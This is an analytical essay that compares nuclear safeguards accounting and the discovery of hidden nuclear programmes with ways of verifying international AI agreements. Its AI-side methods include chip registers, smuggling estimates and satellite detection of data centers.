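In January 2003 the Japanese government reported a discrepancy of this kind at the Tokai reprocessing plant. Over about 25 years, the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected, or about 3% of a total of nearly seven tonnes. After recalculating, the government attributed most of the gap to radioactive decay and to plutonium that had gone into waste. That left 59 kg unaccounted for, still more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA did not conclude that anyone had diverted it. The explanations are plausible, since plutonium-241, one of the isotopes in spent fuel, has a half-life of about 14 years, and the expected error for stored waste is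 25%. But Japan gave them years after much of the plutonium had gone missing from the accounts, far too late to meet any timeliness goal.

One remedy is to calculate the material balance more often. If the plant in the example did so every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of 22 kg, or just under three significant quantities. Monthly balances help less with a slow loss, because if an instrument errs in the same direction every month, the errors add up and the uncertainty over the year is again about 80 kg.

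The agency also relies on containment and surveillance: seals, cameras and sensors that show whether anyone has moved the material. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they do not have to measure it again while the seal is intact. Some seals have a fibre-optic loop and an electronic log of every opening. Radiation detectors at the exits can register plutonium leaving the building. A MUF of 50 kg is much less worrying if inspectors have good evidence that no plutonium left unrecorded. Cameras and seals can't show how much material is missing, and a broken seal doesn't prove that any is, so inspectors have to measure the material again to find out.

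### Keeping a register of chips

Chips are items in the IAEA's sense. If a register lists 100,000 of them at a data center, there should be exactly 100,000, and a shortfall of even one is a real discrepancy. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. They could pick serial numbers from the register at random and ask to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

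$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1,000 chips were missing from a declared stock of 100,000, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of detecting the shortfall. If only 100 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Baker roughly estimates that, under rules covering only compute-intensive AI development in data centers, the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation.

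An inspection can show that the listed chips are present, but not that the list is complete. Inspectors could start tracking new chips at the factories, because so few companies make these chips. TSMC makes the processors and also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a frontier chip to its memory, where no other company can match its scale and yield. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which inspectors follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared facility. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this scheme technically sufficient today, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. They set aside legal and commercial obstacles and the question of how the United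 States and China would check each other's enforcement.

China would have to open its own factories to inspectors too. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

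Of the eight sets of proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations and six would track chip production. Only three would inspect chip factories. Without those inspections, the register would start from the manufacturer's own count. Only one, by Scher and colleagues, would consolidate chips into monitored sites. This would give inspectors fewer places to visit and let them cut the power to a whole site from one point if other checks failed.

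Between inspections, the chips could help to confirm their location. CNAS (2025) proposed that American chip designers add software that would let an owner abroad prove that a chip was not in China. One way is to time the chip's reply to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip must be less than 1,000 km away. That is precise enough to rule out some countries, though not to identify a building. CNAS also proposed that exporters notify the US government whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner.

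Governments may object that such a register would reveal where their most important data centers are. Baker points out that they have accepted similar transparency before. Nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

### Tracing the chips already sold

A chip register opened today would need a count of the chips already in use. The closest thing to such a count is a set of estimates by Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten used in July 2026. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers it did not name, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of these remaining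 chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

These figures appear to measure computing power rather than the number of chips, since they match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. A million of Google's newest TPU chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates its totals from sales figures, company disclosures and analysts' reports. Nobody has a list of serial numbers for the chips behind the 15.7 million figure. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which publishes the most, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, according to its *AI chip sales*.

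Ownership of AI chips is concentrated enough to make a first declaration manageable. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone had about a quarter. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house about 15% of the total, although it had looked only for large ones.

Some chips are also between owners or not yet installed. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be assembling servers for someone else. Epoch AI estimates that, if chips take about three months to go into operation, only about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other four million are like the plutonium in a plant's pipes. An inspector who visited every working data center would not find them.

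A bookkeeping mistake can matter as much as missing chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the organisation found it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, which is roughly the number that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. A treaty body with access to manufacturers' shipping records should count more accurately than researchers who rely on public information, but it would still have to trace chips that their first buyers had resold.

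### How many chips go astray

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the amount of smuggling gives some idea of how well a government can control where chips go. The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

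Epoch AI combined two separate estimates of the number of smuggled AI chips. The first started with court cases and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Adjusting for mistaken allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000.

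The similarity is encouraging, but both figures depend on guesses. The first is especially sensitive to the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at similar rates, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Earlier estimates are of the same order of magnitude, including one of 452,000 H100-equivalents by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology. They provide little independent support, because ChinaTalk built on a CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 and Epoch AI's calculation of dealers' sales follows the same CNAS work.

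Trade records allow a crude version of the IAEA's matching of shipments with receipts. Fortune (2025) reported in March that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the totals don't identify which servers contained them. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, documented only 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. It considers this almost certainly an understatement, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

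An audit of a single company can also leave chips unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. At the company's sites, Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000. A nuclear inspector would record the difference of about 50,000 processors as material unaccounted for (MUF). Their location can't be determined from that figure, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them reached China.

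### Comparing the two accounts

Chips have no official significant quantity, but a compute limit implies one, which is the number of H100s needed to complete a forbidden training run in about a month. The next table converts the gaps in the chip account into this unit, again assuming a 29-day run at 40% of capacity.

| Limit on training runs | H100s needed for one run in 29 days | Runs' worth of chips in 1 million unaccounted for | Runs' worth of chips in 660,000 smuggled |
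|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 660 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10,000 | 100 | 66 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 100,000 | 10 | 7 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1 | Less than 1 |

The reprocessing plant in the earlier example had a detection limit of 33 significant quantities. By this measure, the accounting for the world's chips is worse than the plant's if the limit on a training run is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and better if it is 10<sup>26</sup>. The comparison is rough. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, which makes them harder to use for one large run. But the same chips can begin another run the next month, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium.

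The two gaps also have different causes. The gap at the reprocessing plant comes from the limited precision of inspectors' instruments, which would leave an error of tens of kilograms even if everyone cooperated fully. The gap in the chip account exists because nobody kept the records. Governments could largely avoid this gap for future chips by registering each one at the factory, but for chips already sold they would depend on owners' declarations and searches for undeclared sites.

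Chips sold before a register opens will matter less over time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock kept growing at that rate, the older chips would make up 40% of its computing power after one year and 16% after two. Many would also fail or become too expensive to run, whereas plutonium-239, the main isotope in bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. But at the same growth rate, each year of delay in opening the register would multiply the unregistered stock by about 2.5. An old chip that still works can also perform as many operations as it did when it was new, so it remains just as useful for exceeding a fixed FLOP limit. Inspectors would have to confirm that chips listed as scrapped no longer exist, just as nuclear operators have to measure or estimate the material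 they discard.

Inspectors would learn less from a perfect register of AI chips than they do from a nuclear material account. Nobody can use plutonium in a bomb while it is in a sealed container, so inspectors who know where all of it is have nearly shown that nobody has misused it. A chip, however, can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its registered rack. The owner's name may not identify the user either, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, which American rules generally permit. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem at research reactors, where an operator could make undeclared plutonium without moving the reactor, so they measure the reactor's heat output as well as counting its fuel. Chip inspectors would need a comparable check on the computing itself.

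## How undeclared nuclear programmes were found or missed

Material accountancy has a good record at declared plants. Baker found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, the standard agreement between the IAEA and NPT members without nuclear weapons. Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor after invading Kuwait, but dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Yet Baker lists seven NPT members without nuclear weapons that pursued a bomb: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that the IAEA did not notice, even though their safeguards agreements were in force.

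Comprehensive safeguards were poorly suited to finding hidden sites. They cover facilities that hold nuclear material, and don't require a state to report factories that make equipment such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. The IAEA may ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice it does so only when it already has credible evidence of a violation. It did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there.

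### What gave each programme away

Iraq's enrichment work became known only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors far greater powers than usual. Iraq first declared 23 buildings at its Tuwaitha research centre and a plant at Al Qaim that produced uranium concentrate. Iraq left out four enrichment sites, two weapons sites and the plants that prepared uranium for enrichment, according to an IAEA report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

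Inspections in Iraq began on 15 May 1991, and within three months inspectors had uncovered a nuclear programme that routine safeguards had missed for years. In June, Iraqi authorities refused the second team entry to several sites, but inspectors still found physical evidence. Photographs in the IAEA Bulletin (1992) show huge magnet poles for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by bending beams of its atoms in a magnetic field. By early August, a fourth team had inspected an unfinished centrifuge factory at Al Furat, according to a United Nations chronology.

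North Korea is the only case here where checking a declaration exposed hidden activity. In 1992, soon after it accepted comprehensive safeguards, the first inspections showed that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The discrepancy proved that the declaration was false but did not show where the rest of the plutonium was. American intelligence then pointed the IAEA to undeclared sites. Diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the NPT several years before it acquired nuclear weapons.

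The enrichment plant at Natanz was one of the first two undeclared facilities that the IAEA investigated in Iran. Many accounts credit an Iranian dissident group with revealing them, but Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already tipped off the agency. Iran itself reported a later plant, at Fordow, shortly before Western governments announced its existence, reportedly because it had learned that their intelligence agencies knew about it.

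The Syrian case took longest. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor, which it said was a reactor near completion. Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the building only afterwards. The Syrian government obstructed the investigation and cleared the site (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors also found evidence that contradicted some of its explanations. Syria said one suspicious purchase was for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach of its obligations.

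The investigation then stalled until 2024, when inspectors took samples at three related locations. At one, they found many particles of processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). After President Bashar al-Assad fell that December, Syria's new government opened the suspected sites. In July 2026 it also reported a store that inspectors had not known about. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The IAEA counts ten tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so the store held about seven. Excavation at the bombed site also uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor.

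| Case | Signature | Source of discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment plants | Magnet poles and other large equipment | Inspectors with special powers after a war | Years under routine safeguards, then about three months |
| North Korea's plutonium | A mismatch between the declaration and inspectors' findings | IAEA inspectors | Found at the first inspections, after the plutonium had been separated |
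| Natanz | Largely secret | Intelligence agencies, and perhaps dissidents | The IAEA's inquiry into Iran's covert work ran from 2002 to 2015 |
| Fordow | Largely secret | Western intelligence, then Iran's own report | Inspectors learned of it after the intelligence agencies |
| Syria's reactor | The building; later, uranium particles and a cooling system | Intelligence agencies | 4 years from the bombing to a formal finding, 19 to a full answer |
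| Syria's uranium store | None that outsiders are known to have noticed | Syria's new government | 19 years after the bombing |

The intelligence agencies' own delays don't appear in the table, because they have published little about when and how they found these sites.

### The reforms that followed Iraq

Iraq's near success persuaded governments to strengthen the system with the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA began to apply in the late 1990s. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuges, and the other buildings on a nuclear site.

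The longer declaration gives inspectors more statements to compare with one another. If a plant's waste contains less plutonium than its declared work should have left behind, the missing plutonium may have gone to a secret facility. The protocol also requires states to report centrifuge workshops, which they could lawfully leave out under the old rules. An unreported workshop is now a violation in itself and suggests that there may be an unreported enrichment plant too.

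The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, which lets them visit places outside the routine accounting system, usually with 24 hours' notice. At an undeclared location, they must begin with environmental samples. If these don't settle the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, such as admitting inspectors to a neighbouring location. Inspectors may not check the additional declarations mechanically or systematically, so they need a question that a visit could help answer.

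Environmental sampling works because processing uranium scatters particles too small to see. Inspectors collect samples, and laboratories measure the mix of isotopes in each particle. Even a speck of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across contains more than ten billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, only about 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235, so a much higher share is evidence of enrichment. Particles of natural uranium can be informative too. In Syria, the form of some particles suggested that someone had converted uranium concentrate into oxide, an early step in making fuel.

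A particle shows that somebody handled uranium, but not how much there was or where the rest went. The Syrian samples did not lead inspectors to the 73 tonnes of metal.

The last reform changed how the IAEA uses information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that the agency's analysts compare about once a year for each state: the state's own reports, data from inspections, and everything else, including trade records and information from other governments. For the third stream, a database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear production. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item. This takes the analyst between five minutes and an hour a day.

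These methods worked together in Iran. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, the IAEA evaluated all its information on the country in 2018 and 2019, and this raised questions about possible undeclared material. Inspectors requested complementary access to three suspected sites and found particles of processed uranium at all of them. Iran said one location had been inactive during the period in question, but satellite images contradicted this. The 24-hour rule did not guarantee quick entry, however. Crisis Group records that inspectors reached two of the sites only under a separate agreement with the Iranian government.

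### How far the track record can be trusted

Baker concludes that comprehensive safeguards with an Additional Protocol have had no known major failures. This is a generous summary of very little evidence. He partly acknowledges this by calling the protocol "nearly untested", and he found only one state, Iran, known to have pursued a nuclear weapons programme while applying one. States with something to hide are also less likely to accept a protocol, so the record would probably be clean even if protocols were only moderately good at finding secret plants.

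His definition of failure is also generous, because it counts only violations that went undetected. The system can stop providing assurance without missing a hidden plant if a state withdraws access. Iran never brought its protocol into force, but applied it provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and resumed later. When it stopped again in February 2021, the IAEA lost complementary access throughout the country.

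Safeguards also deserve only part of the credit for the finding that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while in the NPT. A war ended Iraq's programme, and an air strike destroyed Syria's reactor. Baker argues that there are probably few nuclear secrets left to discover, partly because new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. Events in Syria have since supported that argument, but they also show that such revelations can take 19 years.

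Baker is stricter about the IAEA's own ability to find hidden sites. The agency investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities in four countries, and he attributes three of those investigations mainly or entirely to intelligence tips. The fourth was in Iraq, where inspectors had their special powers. This count does not credit inspectors with finding the plutonium discrepancy in North Korea, although he says elsewhere that they discovered it themselves. Almost all the evidence also comes from countries without an Additional Protocol, so it applies more to the old system than to the new one. The protocol did help the IAEA identify past, small-scale undeclared research in South Korea and Egypt.

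Baker also infers that the IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared facilities, partly because the agency has not published one. Krawec's description of the three streams suggests that the process is more systematic than Baker thinks. But it is slow. Sixty states were awaiting a full evaluation for 2021, almost as many as the 61 for 2024.

### What inspectors lost in Iran

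On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, citing years of poor cooperation over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

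Inspectors regained some access for a while, and by November 2025 they had visited many of the facilities that the strikes had not damaged, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran then cancelled the agreement that set out the procedures for these visits, and further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 stopped the work again. Since then, the IAEA has reported inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The figures in the table below come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its June report to its board.

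| Item | Last information | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unverified |
| All enriched uranium | 9,874.9 kg on the same date | Amount and location unverified |
| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops that make them since February 2021 | Number unknown |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared on 12 June 2025, never inspected | Exact location and contents unknown |
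| Bushehr power plant | Regular inspections | Inspected on 12–15 September 2026 |

Just before the strikes, inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. They had only estimated the remaining 8 kg, which contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity and too little for a bomb. Inspectors now can't confirm the whereabouts of the stock, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA has missed its monthly goal for checking such material for nearly 18 months. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the stock survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

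Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors have not visited it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission in November that it does not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets of the 2025 strikes.

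Each side blames the other for the lost access. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States reply, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that Iran cannot suspend its obligations and that no technical or safety reason prevents inspectors from returning. In September the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. An Iranian spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) said that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks. The attacks may explain why Iran has refused access since, but the board had found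 Iran non-compliant the day before they began. Iran's fear also fits the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since inspectors who located the uranium would produce information that an attacker could use.

### Rebuilding a broken record

The IAEA lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken series of measurements, seals and camera recordings that lets inspectors rely on an earlier figure. To restore it, inspectors would need a new report from Iran on its damaged plants and uranium. They would then count the containers, weigh and sample their contents, and compare the results with the figures for June 2025.

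If Iran showed inspectors all 440.9 kg of the uranium, they could confirm the amount fairly quickly, because uranium-235 decays too slowly for the delay to matter. If they found only 350 kg, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble, had leaked from broken containers or had gone elsewhere. Inspectors can estimate normal losses at a working plant from operating experience, but they have no comparable record for a bombed one.

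Even a perfect match would show only that the old stock was intact, not that Iran had produced nothing since. To establish that, inspectors would need to know how many centrifuges Iran has made and where they are, and their record of this has been incomplete since 2021. A new count can restore confidence that a declaration is correct much sooner than it can restore confidence that the declaration is complete.

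This work goes much faster when the government cooperates. Syria reported its uranium store on 17 July 2026, and by 9 September the IAEA had resolved its questions and the board had closed the case (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). In Iraq, where the government often resisted, reconstructing the programme took years. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, 1997) counts 573 inspections by 34 teams between May 1991 and July 1997. They took 5,057 person-days, or almost 14 years of daily work for one person, excluding continuous monitoring.

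### What a search for hidden sites depends on

Baker divides the search into finding a suspicious location and then resolving the suspicion. The first step needs cheap methods that can cover a whole country, even if they produce many false alarms, and the second needs slower, more reliable ones. If a country had 10,000 large industrial buildings and one was a secret plant, a method that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings would leave inspectors with about 100 to investigate. That would be manageable if they had a right of access, but not if it took a political crisis to secure each visit.

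Most leads in these cases came from outside the accounting system. National intelligence agencies supplied the largest share, because they can spy, intercept communications and use better satellites. Their word alone rarely convinces other governments, so inspectors still have to follow up tips and gather evidence. This depends on a few powerful states choosing to share what they know, and they may share less about their allies or themselves.

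Purchases can also reveal an undeclared programme. Shipping documents undermined Syria's explanation, although the IAEA missed South Korea's purchases for its weapons effort. The 2015 deal with Iran required UN approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports, so buying any of them without approval would itself be a violation. Information can also come from defectors, dissidents or a new government that opens its predecessor's files. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

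Late discovery would be a greater problem for AI. A nuclear programme usually needs years to build its plants and produce material, so a discovery two years late can still come in time to prevent a bomb. An AI developer could finish many month-long training runs in two years, and inspectors who then found the data centre could stop only later runs.

Of the evidence used to find nuclear programmes, physical by-products are the hardest to replace in AI verification. Baker sees no obvious AI counterpart to the particles that uranium processing leaves behind. The IAEA faced a similar limit in Iraq, where it warned that even its intrusive monitoring could not guarantee that it would detect weapon studies done on computers (Acronym Institute, 1998). A data center's size and power use are easier to notice than such studies.

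## Finding undeclared data centers

A register of AI chips would not list chips whose owners nobody has traced. Someone with enough of those chips in one building could use them for a forbidden training run, and inspectors would have to find the building. For the largest sites, they would have more evidence than the IAEA had in Syria. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large-scale development needs a lot of physical equipment. The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI had catalogued by late November 2026 can together draw 19.6 gigawatts, while New York City's demand peaks at 11. A site that draws one megawatt is much harder to find, and the strictest proposed limits apply to sites of that size.

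### What a large data center looks like from outside

A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually extends outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the walls, and a substation where the power lines arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Analysts can recognise most of these features in satellite images when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, but they need about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a cooling unit.

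These features are not always visible. Chinese substations often stand inside plain rectangular buildings. Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's own chips, has no obvious fans on the outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space. For now, even a very large site, built openly, can lack visible fans, the most useful feature.

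Construction is easier to follow. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, raise the steel frame, close the roof and then install cooling and power equipment. This usually takes 18 to 30 months, but the fastest projects take less time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), xAI planned to bring its Colossus 2 site to one gigawatt within 12 months of starting work. Even that schedule would give verifiers months of warning before a training run began.

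Images can also expose false statements about a site. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days earlier. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, while the permits covered 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In both cases analysts knew where to look and had a specific claim to test, much like inspectors checking a site that a state has declared.

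Documents provide some of the best evidence of undeclared data centers. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes include blueprints. Fewer such documents are available in many other countries. Baker and colleagues suggest also using suppliers' records, since a data center needs many specialised components besides chips. Workers may also report a site. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would use satellites to look for hidden sites, five would monitor power use and five would protect whistleblowers. But a small site employs fewer people and attracts less attention, so there are fewer records and potential witnesses.

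Thermal images can help show whether a building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly, but warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. For example, one of the largest data centers in the United States, in Rockdale, Texas, belongs to a bitcoin mining company. A thermal satellite image of the site, released in December 2025 by SatVu (2025), which sells such images, shows heat from its cooling systems and substations.

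### From cooling towers to chips in Omaha

Epoch AI uses the size of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site's computers can use, and then uses that power to estimate the number of chips:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server and network overhead}}$$

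IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overheads account for heat from lighting and power supplies, and for the electricity that servers use for parts other than AI chips.

A satellite image of Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives these towers a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. The two figures agree closely, but they confirm only the capacity of the towers. Epoch AI's catalogue entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building. Spare cooling capacity may explain some of the difference, but an inspector would have to ask the operator about the rest.

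The catalogue entry combines a series of images with other records to date the site's growth.

| Date | Evidence | IT power | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| April 2024 | First building's roof finished six months earlier, outside equipment apparently complete | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| November 2024 | Second building's cooling towers just finished | 158 MW | 88,000 |
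| June 2026 | Third building almost complete in May | 237 MW | 199,000 |
| July 2028 (projected) | Cleared land for two more buildings | 395 MW | 904,000 |

The first and third buildings each have 79 megawatts of IT power, but the third adds about 111,000 H100-equivalents and the first only 40,000. Epoch AI assumes that the third building has newer chips, because it infers chip types from what Google was acquiring about three months earlier. For the fifth building, it projects about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the same power. Analysts who misjudged the chip generation could therefore be wrong about a site's compute by a factor of several, even if they knew its exact power.

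Errors in the power estimate are usually smaller. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its six sources for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

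### Measuring known sites and finding unknown ones

Epoch AI's catalogue began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that by 3 December 2026 the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%), up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten give. The share roughly tripled with a year of further searching, so the earlier figure was low more because the search was incomplete than because Epoch AI could not detect the remaining sites.

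Neither figure measures how well analysts would find a site that a government had left out of its declaration. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media, and then uses images to locate and measure it. Most of the sites it tracks are in the United States, where companies advertise their projects and local governments publish permits. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it may have missed a significant amount of compute spread across sites below 100 megawatts.

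Its analysts have found some sites from images, but in small areas where they already expected to find one. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. According to the Federation of American Scientists report, satellite images are poorly suited to identifying data centers without such leads, because even the largest buildings may look too generic. The report finds them much better suited to following construction at a known location.

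A nationwide search would also be expensive. The same report puts commercial images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers roughly 9.6 million square kilometres, so photographing the whole country once would cost about $144 million even at the lowest price, and verifiers would have to keep buying new images to catch later construction. They could save most of that by starting with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which show land clearing and large buildings at ten-metre resolution, and buying detailed images only of suspicious places. Baker recommends the same sequence for nuclear sites.

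### Where detection stops

The best available test of how small a data center satellites can detect comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognises data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is encouraging, but the program could still miss a fair number of sites that large. A program that found 30 sites out of 30, for example, could have a true miss rate of almost 10%.

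Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the drop to the cooling equipment needed at each size. The table compares their three smaller sizes with a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, slightly larger than Google's Omaha site at the end of 2024. The last column again assumes that the chips run at 40% of their capacity.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Signature | Similar buildings | Largest run in 29 days |
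|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large halls with rows of cooling units and generators, and a substation | Few, apart from other data centers | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
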